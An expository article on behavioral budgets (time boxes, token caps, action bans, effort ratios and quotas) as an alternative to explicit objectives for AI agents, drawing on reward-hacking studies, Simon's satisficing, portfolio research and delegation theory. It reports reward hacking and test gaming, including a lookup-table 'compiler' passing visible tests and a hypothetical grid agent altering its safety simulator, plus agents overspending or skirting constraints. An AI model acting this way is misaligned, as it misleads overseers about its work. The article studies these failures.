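# Coarse Behavioral Budgets as an Alternative to Explicit Goals for AI Agents

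## What a behavioral budget is and how it differs from a goal

A behavioral budget limits what an AI agent does or fixes how it divides its work. It can set how many hours the agent runs, how much text it generates, or what share of its effort goes to each activity, but it doesn't state the result anyone wants. Designers more often steer agents with an objective, which states or scores the result the agent should bring about. Objectives are hard to write well, and a capable system that pursues a slightly wrong one can do real damage, so some people have asked whether rough limits on conduct might be safer. The idea has roots in the study of bounded rationality, the economics of delegation, and reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does). It became a practical matter once companies began to leave agents running unsupervised for hours.

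Suppose a software team leaves a coding agent running overnight on the team's codebase. On Monday the team tells it to get the highest score it can on the automated tests. On Tuesday the team instead tells it to spend 80% of its effort consolidating existing work and 20% on new ideas, to stop after eight hours, and to delete nothing. Monday's instruction specifies a result and lets the agent decide how to reach it, while Tuesday's mostly specifies how the agent should work and leaves the result open.

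### Agents, objectives and reward hacking

The agent that runs overnight has two parts. A language model produces text, and a program called the scaffold, or harness, runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and can stop it. *SIA* (2026) defines the scaffold as "every part of the agent that is fixed code rather than model output". *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints a complete loop, the core of a scaffold, in 18 lines. The program sends the model the task and a record of what has happened so far, runs any tool the model calls, returns the output, and repeats until the model gives a final answer. If the program reaches a maximum number of rounds first, it ends with an error. That maximum is already a behavioral budget, and the model does not control it. An open-ended agent runs in the same kind of loop but keeps choosing its own next task, with no fixed end point.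 Tuesday's agent is close to this, since nobody has told it what to build.

Monday's test score is a proxy objective, meaning the objective the agent is given, which only approximates what the team wants. The team wants software that works, but it can score only what its tests check. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy in a way the designers did not want. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a written specification and a set of visible tests, and withheld a second set that combined the same features without adding requirements. One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. An agent using OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible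 tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The scaffold's search program selected the table because it had the higher visible score.

Exploits that blatant were rare in those runs. More often, the agents wrote features that passed their separate tests but failed when combined as a user would combine them. However, *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that the leading coding models tend to cheat on hard problems by obtaining the answer instead of deriving it. Both studies document the weakness of a test score as an objective, but neither tested whether agents behave better when given a budget instead.

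Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the concept exact. Write T(π) for the true value of a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) and P(π) for its value under the proxy. The pair is hackable if the allowed set of policies contains some π and π′ with

T(π) < T(π′) and P(π) > P(π′),

so that moving from π′ to π raises the proxy and lowers the truth. Their example is a robot that cleans three equally important rooms and earns a reward only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy, against 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, while the true values are 1 and 2. They then proved a discouraging result. If the allowed set includes every policy, randomized ones too, a proxy that does not simply reproduce the true ranking can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. A constant proxy is safe to maximize because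 it ranks nothing, and for the same reason it gives no guidance.

A budget changes a different part of this definition by shrinking the set of allowed policies. Skalse and colleagues found that non-trivial unhackable pairs exist for any finite set of policies. But an eight-hour limit still allows a vast range of policies, including randomized ones, so a team that puts a time limit around a flawed score cannot rely on this result. The limit may reduce how far the agent gets with a bad plan, but it does not correct how the score ranks plans.

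### Kinds of budget

We can classify most budgets by what they count, whether the figure is a ceiling, a floor or a ratio, and whether anything outside the model enforces it. A limit is hard if an outside mechanism stops the run, and advisory if the designers tell the model about the limit and rely on it to comply. The table classifies Tuesday's instructions in these three ways, along with a few others the team might have added.

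| Instruction | What it counts | Figure | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after eight hours (a time box) | Time | Ceiling | Hard, if the scaffold ends the run |
| Use at most two million tokens (word fragments) | Tokens | Ceiling | Hard or advisory |
| Delete nothing | One kind of action | Ceiling of zero | Hard, if the team withholds the permission |
| 80% consolidation, 20% new ideas (an effort ratio) | Kinds of action | Ratio | Usually advisory |
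| Make one attempt in ten unlike the earlier ones (a novelty quota) | Novelty | Floor | Hard only if a program measures the difference |
| Leave all but 30 files as they were | Change to the world | Ceiling | Hard, if the scaffold checks each write |

Even easily measured quantities take some care to count. Docker's *Budget*, a manual page for a tool that runs agents, describes limits on money, tokens and working time. Only the time agents spend working counts, so a budget can't run out while the user is away. Agents under one budget share its limits, so a run can't increase its allowance by starting more sub-agents. A model with no listed price adds nothing to the spending total, so a five-dollar ceiling doesn't limit an unpriced model running on the team's own machine, though the program prints a warning.

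"Consolidation" can't be measured directly. Somebody has to decide whether rewriting a module is consolidation or a new idea, and an agent that spends 80% of its hours on consolidation could easily make only 40% of its changes there. "Delete nothing" is also ambiguous, though it sounds more precise, because an agent that overwrites a file with a blank page has arguably complied. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates internal budgets, which measure an agent's computation, from external ones, which measure its actions. The distinction matters a good deal for safety because an agent may reason for eight hours without changing anything outside the machine, but it can erase a database with a single command.

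The choice between a ceiling and a floor matters because an agent can keep to any ceiling by doing nothing, so it may always stop when it is unsure. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, relied on that option by making inaction the default where two of its highest-level principles conflict. A floor removes the option. Suppose Tuesday's agent has finished the useful consolidation by two in the morning and has no new idea worth trying. If the 20% is a minimum share of an eight-hour night, the agent must still spend 96 minutes on novelty, perhaps by rewriting a module that worked. A ratio is less strict at the start, because an agent that does no work doesn't break it, but once work begins, every hour of consolidation requires 15 minutes of new ideas. "Up to 20%" would avoid this, but it would also allow the agent to explore nothing.

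In practice, an agent can come to treat a ceiling as a target. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) includes 72 tasks that an agent could already solve with cheap evidence, and all three models tested spent more on them as their budget grew. One of them, Gemini, did unnecessary deep research in 19.4% of cases under the loosest budget. The experiment didn't compare budgets with goals, and it measured spending and task success rather than harm. But it suggests that an agent allowed to work for eight hours may find enough to do to fill them.

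Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a clear example of an advisory limit. The model sees a running countdown of its remaining tokens and uses it to pace its work, but the limit is "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and the model may exceed it when stopping an action would be more disruptive than finishing it. A separate setting cuts off each response at a fixed length, regardless of what the model is doing. Docker's limits are hard, and a run that reaches one cannot resume until someone edits the configuration. But the program checks these limits only between turns, so a run can exceed one during the turn already under way.

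An advisory limit's effect depends on how the model interprets it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that acknowledged a constraint on modifying tests and then wrote a new file into the test folder. Whether that broke the rule is debatable, but a read-only folder would have blocked the write. The team can likewise enforce Tuesday's eight-hour limit and ban on deletion through the agent's environment. It can hardly do the same for the 80/20 split unless the scaffold includes a judge of what counts as a new idea, and the judge's verdict would be another proxy that the agent could game, like the test score.

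Hard limits also have a drawback. In explaining the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic grants that specific rules make behavior more predictable and testable, but warns that models can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. For example, an agent forbidden to delete anything might find that it has accidentally published a password in a file, and the rule would stop it from deleting the password.

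### What chooses inside the budget

Tuesday's instruction rules out some nights' work and permits a great deal of other work, but it doesn't specify what to do first. A budget alone never determines which action to take. Even satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough, requires some standard of "good enough". Within the budget's limits, the choice depends on something else, such as a task from the user, a reward, or the habits the model acquired in training.

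Those habits show most clearly when nothing else directs the agent. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a small language model file tools, encouraged it to be curious, and had it set its own tasks. Over repeated runs it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for square numbers, which are common exercises in the text such models are trained on. Ou (2026), in *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, put Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex on clean machines with no goal. At every restart Claude built Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of patterns on a grid, and Codex built a to-do list. Ou also tried an 80/20 guideline, "not even a goal per se". Both accounts are informal and neither measured safety, but both suggest that an agent without a goal still has strong tendencies.

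*Coding or Cheating?* notes that developers train coding models mostly by rewarding them for passing tests. If so, Tuesday's overnight agent may still habitually pursue a version of Monday's objective, even with the score removed from its instruction. How strong this effect is remains an open question.

Replacing a goal with a budget is therefore a different proposal from adding a budget to a goal. The 2025 *Model Spec* adds a budget to a goal. The user sets a task, such as booking a business trip, and the agent works within a "scope of autonomy" that can record the allowed tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, and that must include a shutdown timer. (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI has since reorganized the document around five values.) Docker's and Anthropic's limits also normally apply to agents that have a task. Results from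 such systems are weak evidence about an agent with limits and no task, because the task may be what kept the agent from misbehaving. Ou's goalless runs are equally weak evidence about an agent with a sales target and a spending cap.

### What "safer" could mean

Much of the research on budgets does not measure safety. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), an agent that tracked its remaining budget, with an allowance of 10, was about as accurate as a standard agent with an allowance of 100 (12.8% against 12.6%). It also made 40.4% fewer search calls and cost 31.3% less, but none of these figures measure harm.

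Asking a model how it would behave is a poor substitute for watching the agent act. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a scaffold changes what a model receives and what it can do, so its answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of how it behaves as an agent. The paper describes its case as preliminary, but it is still a good reason to prefer measures taken from actual runs.

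One such measure is the number of rule violations. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts an agent as violating the policy if it edits or deletes tests, even if its final answer is correct, but not if it only reads the test files. A count based on outcomes would miss some of those edits. Counting violations can also mislead in studies of budgets, because a budget is itself a rule. An agent that exceeds its token limit less often has become more obedient, which is welcome, but the limit may have served only to save money.

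Side effects are changes to the world that the task did not call for. OpenAI's list of effects for an agent to control includes spending money, sending emails, deleting files, widening permissions and delegating to other agents. An evaluator can count most of these from a log. On Monday the team could compare the log with what the task needed, but on Tuesday there is no task, so the team would have to choose another baseline, such as the codebase from the evening before.

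Someone worried about catastrophe will care more about the worst run than the typical one. Zhao and colleagues reported both, using the 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden scores to represent the bad runs. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Severe cases persisted as the search went on and often got worse. The gap measures how misleading a test report is, not how much damage a run does, but the same method would work for damage. It needs many runs, because a team can learn very little about the worst run in a hundred from a handful of uneventful ones.

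Ease of stopping is a separate property. An evaluator can record whether the agent halts at the limit or on command, how far it overshoots, and whether it gives up unprompted when it should. Lin and colleagues found that five frontier agents were consistently over-optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed instead of alerting the user. Stopping promptly can also conflict with limiting side effects. If the scaffold kills Tuesday's agent at the eight-hour mark, halfway through moving the team's data to a new format, the time box has worked as intended but the team is left with a broken database. The 2025 *Model Spec* suggested backups and dry runs before irreversible steps, in case something shut the system down in the middle of one.

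## Why a rough limit can do better than a detailed objective

A rough limit can be preferable to a detailed objective for two different reasons. An agent may lack the information to work out what is best, in which case elaborate calculation can do worse than a crude rule. Or it may understand the world well but have the wrong objective, in which case its understanding makes it more dangerous. The distinction matters because learning more about the world solves the first problem but can worsen the second.

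### Stopping at good enough

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) criticized the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his options, can rank every outcome and picks the best. Simon saw no evidence that anyone makes such calculations in a situation of any complexity. He proposed that people set a minimum for a satisfactory outcome, which psychologists call the aspiration level. They then examine options one at a time and take the first that meets it, so they don't have to estimate how much effort further search would take.

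In Simon's example, a homeowner considers $15,000 an acceptable price and must answer each offer before seeing the next. Simon also showed that an optimizing seller would accept any offer above the average price they would get by refusing it and selling optimally later. Calculating that average requires nearly complete information about future offers.

Suppose an owner receives one offer a day, each equally likely to be any amount between $10,000 and $20,000, and must sell by the third day. The best plan is to accept anything above $16,250 on the first day, anything above $15,000 on the second, and any offer on the third. This plan brings in $16,953 on average. An owner who holds out for $15,000 on the first two days averages $16,875, which is only $78 less. But if the owner calculates perfectly while wrongly believing that offers run from $15,000 to $25,000, the plan that seems best is to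 reject every offer until the third day, which averages $15,000.

An owner who held out for roughly $20,000 would do just as badly. Simon's answer was to let the aspiration level rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, so an owner who gets no acceptable offers gradually lowers the price.

Settling for a good enough option can require far less calculation. Simon estimated that 16 chess moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ variations. By looking for a clearly winning position instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of two middle-game positions.

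In a 1956 sequel, Simon shifted his attention from the chooser to its surroundings. He imagined a simple creature that wanders until it sees food, then goes to eat it. Where food is common enough, the creature survives without weighing one option against another. He wrote that organisms "satisfice" rather than optimize. Whether a crude rule is good enough therefore depends a great deal on how much harm a poor choice does in that environment. An overnight coding agent can safely make many more poor choices on a copy of the codebase than on live customer data.

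Simon's rule is not quite a behavioral budget, because the aspiration level describes a result and is therefore a loose objective. Only the decision to stop searching resembles a budget. With nothing but a time limit, the owner would have to accept whatever offer was available on Friday evening. Simon's argument supports searching less, but not searching without any idea of what counts as success, and he was concerned with the effort of calculation, not with harm.

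### Equal shares against optimized ones

Investing offers a more direct test. An investor can estimate how each asset will behave and calculate the best way to divide the money, or can put an equal share, 1/N, into each of N assets. Equal division is a behavioral budget in the strict sense because it sets the shares without specifying a result to achieve. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared equal division with 14 optimizing models on seven datasets and found that none of the models was consistently better.

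*1/N*, a 2006 draft of the article, describes how the researchers tested the models on monthly returns for groups of stocks, including sectors of the S&P 500, American industries and national stock indexes. They used each model to choose a portfolio based on the previous 120 months of returns, recorded the portfolio's return the following month, then moved forward a month and repeated this. Their main measure was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. They also compared how much trading each model required and what risk-free return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio.

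The basic optimizer, which Harry Markowitz devised in 1952, looks for the best trade-off between average return and variance. With hindsight it easily beats equal division. On months it has not seen, it did much worse:

| Data | Markowitz, with hindsight | Markowitz, on new months | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 sectors | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| National stock indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
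| Stocks grouped by size and value, with four market factors | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

The draft explains the collapse with two nearly identical assets. Both have a true average return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99, so the best division is half and half. Suppose the investor overestimates the first return by one point, at 9%. With equal volatilities, the optimizer's weights are proportional to each asset's estimated return minus 0.99 times the other's:

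9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91.

Dividing each by their sum, 0.17, gives 635% in the first asset and −535% in the second, where a negative share means selling borrowed assets. The investor takes these positions to exploit a difference in average return that doesn't exist. Both assets have a true average return of 8%, so the portfolio does too, but its volatility rises from 20% to about 26%.

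In 2009 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton used a standard piece of statistics to explain why simple rules can win in this way. A method's expected error has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far a method's average answer is from the best one, and variance is how much its answers change from one sample to another. Dividing money equally among assets ignores the data, so it has no variance, but it may have a large bias. Suppose the best division between two assets is 60/40. Equal division always misses by 10 points, for a squared error of 100. An optimizer that is right on average, but whose answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, has an average squared error of 900. Its variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, so it needs nine times as much data to match equal division.

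The real models need far more data. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the optimizers would need around 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Practitioners typically use five or ten years.

In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins finds that the research behind this story is messier than retellings suggest, since they often present it as a triumph for simple rules. DeMiguel and colleagues say that they use equal division as a benchmark and do not recommend it. They expect optimizers to do better when data is plentiful, when assets are few, and when the best portfolio is much better than an equal one.

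Newer data support this. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the comparison with returns up to 2023. Again, no model beat equal division in every case, but the number of statistically significant wins on the Sharpe ratio rose from 5 to 19, which they attribute to more volatile markets. When they let the models use all past data instead of the latest 120 months, the basic optimizer's Sharpe ratio on the industry data rose from 0.065 to 0.395, compared with 0.221 for equal division. This improvement required at most about 490 months of data, though for 11 assets rather than 25. Equal division is hard to beat when estimates are poor but can do much worse than an optimizer once they improve.

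The most useful result for designers of agents may be a less famous one, that a limit on actions helped most when DeMiguel and colleagues also removed the least reliable part of the objective. The limit was a ban on short selling (selling borrowed assets), which rules out positions like the −535% above. Adding the ban to the optimizers greatly reduced trading but improved Sharpe ratios only modestly. The model with the best Sharpe ratios kept the ban but ignored expected returns, the hardest quantity to estimate, and only minimized variance.

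So here a budget did compete directly with detailed objectives, and it held its own. But the researchers measured return, risk and trading, not safety in any broader sense, and the setting was kind to equal division. Every asset on the menu was a broad group of stocks, so an equal share of any of them was unlikely to ruin anyone. An agent that divided its night equally between testing, tidying and deleting old files would spend a third of it on deletion. Somebody still has to decide what goes on the menu. (The economics of delegation has a related idea, in which an employer who can't tell which choice is right fixes how often the agent may make each one.)

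The analogy also applies only partly to reward hacking. The optimizers in these tests had roughly the right objective but bad estimates, so more data would have helped them. If an agent's test score leaves out something the team cares about, running the tests more times won't correct it.

### When the objective itself is wrong

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalize the misspecification argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a true reward T gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1 according to the designer's preferences. The agent never sees T. It receives a proxy reward P, which the designer sets in advance, and learns exactly how the environment responds to each policy. It then follows the policy with the highest expected P. Both rewards are "consequentialist" in that they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

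The mutual information between the two rewards, I(T; P), measures in bits how much P reveals about T. Whether the designer conveys preferences through ratings, code or a written constitution, a message of fixed length must contain at least I(T; P) bits. For the agent to be safe, I(T; P) must be at least the minimum given by the theorem.

The researchers also define "safe", using two reference points. The first is the best expected result of a policy chosen without knowing the environment or T. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. It falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second is the best expected result when a fully competent agent maximizes a reward unrelated to T. A superintelligent robot doing this would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary standard, and people would probably fare badly. Catastrophe means an expected result below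 a safety threshold s, which lies between these two points.

The first theorem then says that an agent can reach the threshold only if

I(T; P) ≥ D(s ‖ q) / a.

Here q is the value of competently pursuing an unrelated reward, plus half a standard deviation. D(s ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, applied to two coins that land heads with probabilities s and q:

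D(s ‖ q) = s log₂(s/q) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − q)).

The requirement grows as good outcomes become rarer. The number a is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. Dividing by a small a makes the requirement much larger, because any one good outcome may be out of reach and the proxy must in effect list many acceptable alternatives.

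Suppose s is 0.5 and q is 0.001. Then D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is roughly the length of a novel. If a is one in a billion, the minimum is about a thousand novels' worth. A designer could supply either amount. But for a coding agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The inequality has been proved, but the claim that its right-hand side is impractically large is a judgment, and nobody has measured the quantities it depends on.

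The theorem also requires that what the agent can bring about be statistically independent of what the designer wants. More questionably, it requires the values of different outcomes to be independent of each other, so that learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. Human preferences are plainly not like that. A second theorem relaxes this condition by sorting outcomes into clusters, with perfect generalization within each cluster and none between them. The researchers argue that *a* would stay tiny, since similar outcomes should be about equally hard to reach. This is plausible for narrow clusters, but much less so for a broad one such as "the software works and nothing is missing", because a capable agent can nearly always reach some outcome of that kind.

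If the conditions do hold and the designer supplies too few bits, the expected result falls below the threshold. This is an average over possible environments and preferences, so an individual agent may still avoid disaster. But greater skill now tends to make an agent less safe, the reverse of the usual relation. Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains the code for an electricity grid, with a reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Random actions would cause minor disruptions at worst. A very competent agent notices that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger them, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could close that loophole but could not list all the others beforehand.

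Their third theorem is the one that gives hope to advocates of limits. The researchers start from an even mixture of the policies that look best in complete ignorance, and let the agent move away from that mixture at a price. It maximizes

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (divergence from the starting mixture),

where λ stands for optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the proxy, and as λ grows it pursues the proxy harder. Provided that some of the starting policies are really better than others, then however few bits the designer can send, there is a proxy and a positive λ for which the agent does better than ignorance. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It is a statement of existence, so it doesn't tell a designer how to find the right λ, and it doesn't promise that one exists for the flawed proxy the designer already has.

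### Whether a budget limits the right thing

Restricting an agent's capability is different from giving it a time limit, such as eight hours. Marklund and colleagues mention two practical restrictions, keeping a trained policy close to an earlier one and stopping its training early. They interpret both as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. A time limit on a trained model restricts only what it learns during that run. If the model already knows from training how test suites work and how to fool them, it may need only ten minutes to do so. A faster or more capable model can also do more in the same eight hours, so a limit that suits this year's agent may do very little to restrain the next.

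A limit on effort does restrict optimization in the theorem's sense when an agent makes random attempts and keeps whichever scores best. Choosing the best of n attempts moves the result away from random choice by at most log₂ n bits, which is about 3.3 bits for ten attempts and 10 bits for a thousand, so capping the attempts also caps the optimization pressure. The bound fails once the agent can reason its way to a high-scoring exploit on the first try.

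Effort ratios look worse by this standard. Telling an agent to spend 20% of its time on new ideas doesn't restrict what it learns, and exploration is one of the main ways to learn how an environment can be exploited. An 80/20 split may be a sensible way to organize work, but the theorem gives no reason to think it is safer than spending no time on new ideas.

Limits on actions help in a different way. If the team withholds enough permissions, even an agent with an arbitrary goal can't do much harm, so q rises toward s. As the divergence between the two shrinks to zero, so does the number of bits the designer must supply. By this reasoning, "delete nothing", enforced from outside, improves safety more than "stop after eight hours", at least if deletion is among the worst things the agent could do.

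The theorem applies to an agent that maximizes a fixed score of outcomes. Tuesday's instruction sets a budget but no such score, so the theorem implies neither catastrophe nor safety for Tuesday's agent. Marklund and colleagues point out that companies usually deploy models with fixed parameters, and that these models don't explicitly optimize an objective in use, though they may behave as if they did.

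*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, offers a cleaner way to measure the harm. The baseline is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. An agent that leaves things worse than this has done damage, but not necessarily caused a catastrophe. A robot that knocks over a vase, for example, has only done damage. The paper therefore measures how far the result has fallen from the baseline toward the value of a world that bears no relation to what people want. For Tuesday's run, the team could set the baseline by asking what the codebase would have been worth the next morning without the agent.

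### The agent that keeps checking

An agent that satisfices, or wants only enough of something, can still have a reason to go to extremes, because there is no limit to the resources it may use to make sure it has enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this objection in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose an AI has the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. It makes them and counts them, but it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly. So it counts again, then builds better instruments for counting, and then perhaps more computers to look for mistakes in its reasoning.

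The agent gets a reward of 1 if there are a million paperclips and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is the probability of success. Raising that probability from 99.9% to 99.99% still increases the expected reward, and the goal includes no penalty for what the agent does to achieve this. Changing the target to "at least a million" doesn't help much, because turning a continent into paperclips also satisfies that goal. A satisficer takes the first adequate plan it finds, which could be that one.

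Simon's homeowner stops because searching is tiresome and the offer is good enough, so satisficing in this sense is a way of searching. Bostrom's agent instead has "good enough" written into its goal and maximizes the chance of achieving it. Simon's own formal rule is close to Bostrom's version, since it requires an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. In an uncertain world, there may be no such action. A person then lowers the aspiration level, but an agent with a fixed level might keep looking for certainty.

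The objection to satisficing goals is strong, but adding a hard limit can help. If the scaffold stops the run after eight hours, the counting stops too, whether or not the agent is sure. A designer could instead subtract a penalty for resource use from the reward, but would then have to weight every resource correctly, and a mistake in the weights would misspecify the objective again. A hard limit needs no weights, but it works only on what the scaffold controls. If the agent has started a job on another machine, that job may keep counting after the run ends.

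### Aiming at a range

Designers of aspiration-based agents try to avoid maximization altogether. Their agent chooses actions so that the expected number of paperclips equals a million, or falls within a set range around it, rather than maximizing the chance of making a million or at least a million. Once the expected number is in that range, the agent gains nothing by recounting the paperclips again.

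In the simplest version, the agent calculates at each step the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve, and its aspiration must lie between them. It then picks two actions, one with an expected total at or below the aspiration and one with an expected total at or above it, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the overall expected total equal the aspiration. If the first action leads to an expected 4 apples and the second to 10, an agent that aspires to 6 takes the first with probability 2/3. After seeing what happens, it adjusts the aspiration for the next step and repeats. The designers have proved that the agent meets its aspiration on average if its model of the world is correct and the aspiration was achievable at the start.

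Requiring an agent to meet a target only on average still permits extreme outcomes. An agent that must restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level could randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, and its expected temperature would be exactly right. The design's advantage is that far more policies usually meet an aspiration than maximize a score, so the agent can choose among them on other grounds. The designers propose generic safety criteria for that choice, such as how much the agent changes its environment, how extreme its actions are and how unpredictably it behaves. These criteria barely depend on the desired result. They closely resemble behavioral budgets, and the design relies mainly on them to keep the agent safe.

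Good criteria are hard to write even for a toy problem. Suppose an agent wants 14 apples by the end of a week and can harvest or eat up to six a day. When one simple criterion required it to keep its remaining aspiration near the middle of what was still achievable, it harvested the maximum of six on each of the first two days. When another required it to keep each day's change moderate, it did nothing for four days and had to harvest the maximum on the last two. Both criteria were meant to prevent extreme actions, but they failed because they didn't take enough of the following days into account.

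These results apply to small, fully specified environments in which programmers write the agent's decision procedure by hand. A language model learns its habits from training and has no such procedure, so telling it to aim for a range gives none of the proved guarantees. The designers also concede that an aspiration-based agent might cause another agent to maximize. They warn against strictly minimizing any combined safety score, because the score would probably omit something and become another flawed objective. They prefer that the agent keep some randomness in its choices, as quantilizers do by picking at random from the better-scoring part of a range of ordinary actions.

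## Quotas for an agent whose preferences are unknown

A designer who writes an agent's decision procedure can choose what the agent tries to do, but an employer has to delegate to people whose preferences it can't set and may not know. These people often understand the work better than the employer does. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how much freedom the employer (the "principal") should give such an employee (the "agent"). In several of their models, the best rule is a quota, which fixes how often the agent takes each action and lets the agent decide in which cases to take it.

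### A hundred proposals

Suppose a foundation asks an agent to screen 100 research proposals and investigate the promising ones. Investigating a proposal is worth v to the foundation after costs, and only the agent knows v. The agent gains v + b, where b is a fixed taste for investigating that the foundation doesn't share. If the values of v are the whole numbers from −79 to 20, one for each proposal, then 20 proposals are worth investigating, with a total value of 210.

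If b is 100, the agent gains something from every proposal, so it investigates all of them and the foundation loses 2,950. Now suppose the foundation requires exactly 20 investigations. Whichever 20 the agent picks, it gets

(sum of their v) + 20b.

The second term is the same for every choice, so the agent maximizes the first by picking the 20 best. The foundation gets its 210 without knowing b or even whether b is positive. A lazy agent with b = −10 would investigate only ten proposals if left alone, and a quota of exactly 20 makes it investigate ten more. A ceiling of 20 would restrain the eager agent but would not change what the lazy one does.

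The foundation needs a rough idea of how many proposals are good. A quota of 30 brings in 165 and a quota of 10 brings in 155, so if the agent is eager, even a guess that is off by half is far better than no quota.

All this depends on b being the same for every proposal. Suppose instead that the agent gets an extra 100 only for flashy proposals, and that there are 20 of these, with merits from −39 to −20. The agent fills the quota with them, and the foundation loses 590 even though the agent has kept to the quota. The bonus no longer cancels because it now depends on which 20 proposals the agent picks. If the foundation can recognize a flashy proposal, it can set one quota for flashy proposals and another for plain ones, so that the bonus is constant within each group. To do this, it has to know which trait the agent favors and the right number for each group.

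### Why lying stops paying

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved a much more general result about quotas on what people report. A group faces the same kind of decision K times. Each member knows their own preferences, which vary independently from one decision to the next according to known frequencies. The designer has a rule, f, that would turn everyone's true preferences into a good decision. People would exaggerate if asked about one decision at a time, so the designer asks about all K together, requires each person's reports to match the known frequencies, and applies f as if the reports were true.

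In their voting example, two people choose between two options, with preferences of strength −2, −1, 1 or 2, all equally likely. On a single vote, anyone with a mild preference would claim a strong one. Under the quota, each person must claim each strength on exactly a quarter of the votes. Someone who reports a 1 as a 2 must therefore report a real 2 as something weaker, giving up influence where they care more to gain it where they care less.

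The theorem requires f to be ex ante Pareto efficient, meaning that no other rule would raise one person's average payoff without lowering someone else's. Then, as K grows, there are equilibria in which people lie on a share of the decisions that shrinks to zero, and so does the chance that any given decision differs from what f would have chosen. A person who is as truthful as the quota allows can also get nearly the intended payoff, whatever the others do.

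In the proof, someone shuffles their true reports among the decisions. This leaves the frequencies unchanged, so the other people face the same mix of reports and are no worse off. If the shuffler gained, the designer could build the same shuffle into f and make one person better off without making anyone else worse off, which contradicts the assumption that f was efficient. People therefore lie only when they must because their actual preferences don't match the quota. Jackson and Sonnenschein put the share of these forced lies on the order of 1/√K. For example, if each proposal has a 20% chance of being good, the number of good ones in a batch of 100 has a standard deviation of 4, or 4% of the batch. In a batch of 10,000, the standard deviation is 40, or 0.4%.

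The original theorem slightly understated how much people would lie. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, give an example with three decisions, where a person must report types A, B and C once each but is really A, A and B. Reporting A, C, B takes only one lie. But if being treated as a C is terrible for an A, the person prefers to report A, B, C, which takes two. In general, the number of lies can be up to the number of types minus one, times the minimum the quota forces. The share of reports that are lies still shrinks to zero as the number of decisions grows, so the theorem holds with a looser bound.

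A bigger gap between this theorem and the foundation's problem is that the rule f serves the people who make the reports, whereas the foundation has interests of its own. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) covers that case. With enough decisions, quotas can implement a principal's rule if and only if the rule is "cyclically monotone", which for a single agent means that the agent can't gain by shuffling its true reports among the cases. The rule "Investigate if v is positive" passes this test when b is constant. It fails when the agent has a taste for flashy proposals, because the agent would exchange a good plain proposal for a bad flashy one. Ball and Kattwinkel also prove that no other way of linking the decisions can implement more rules in the limit, even with payments. So if the foundation can't recognize flashiness itself, a cleverer contract won't solve the problem.

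### Rankings, quotas and fixed totals

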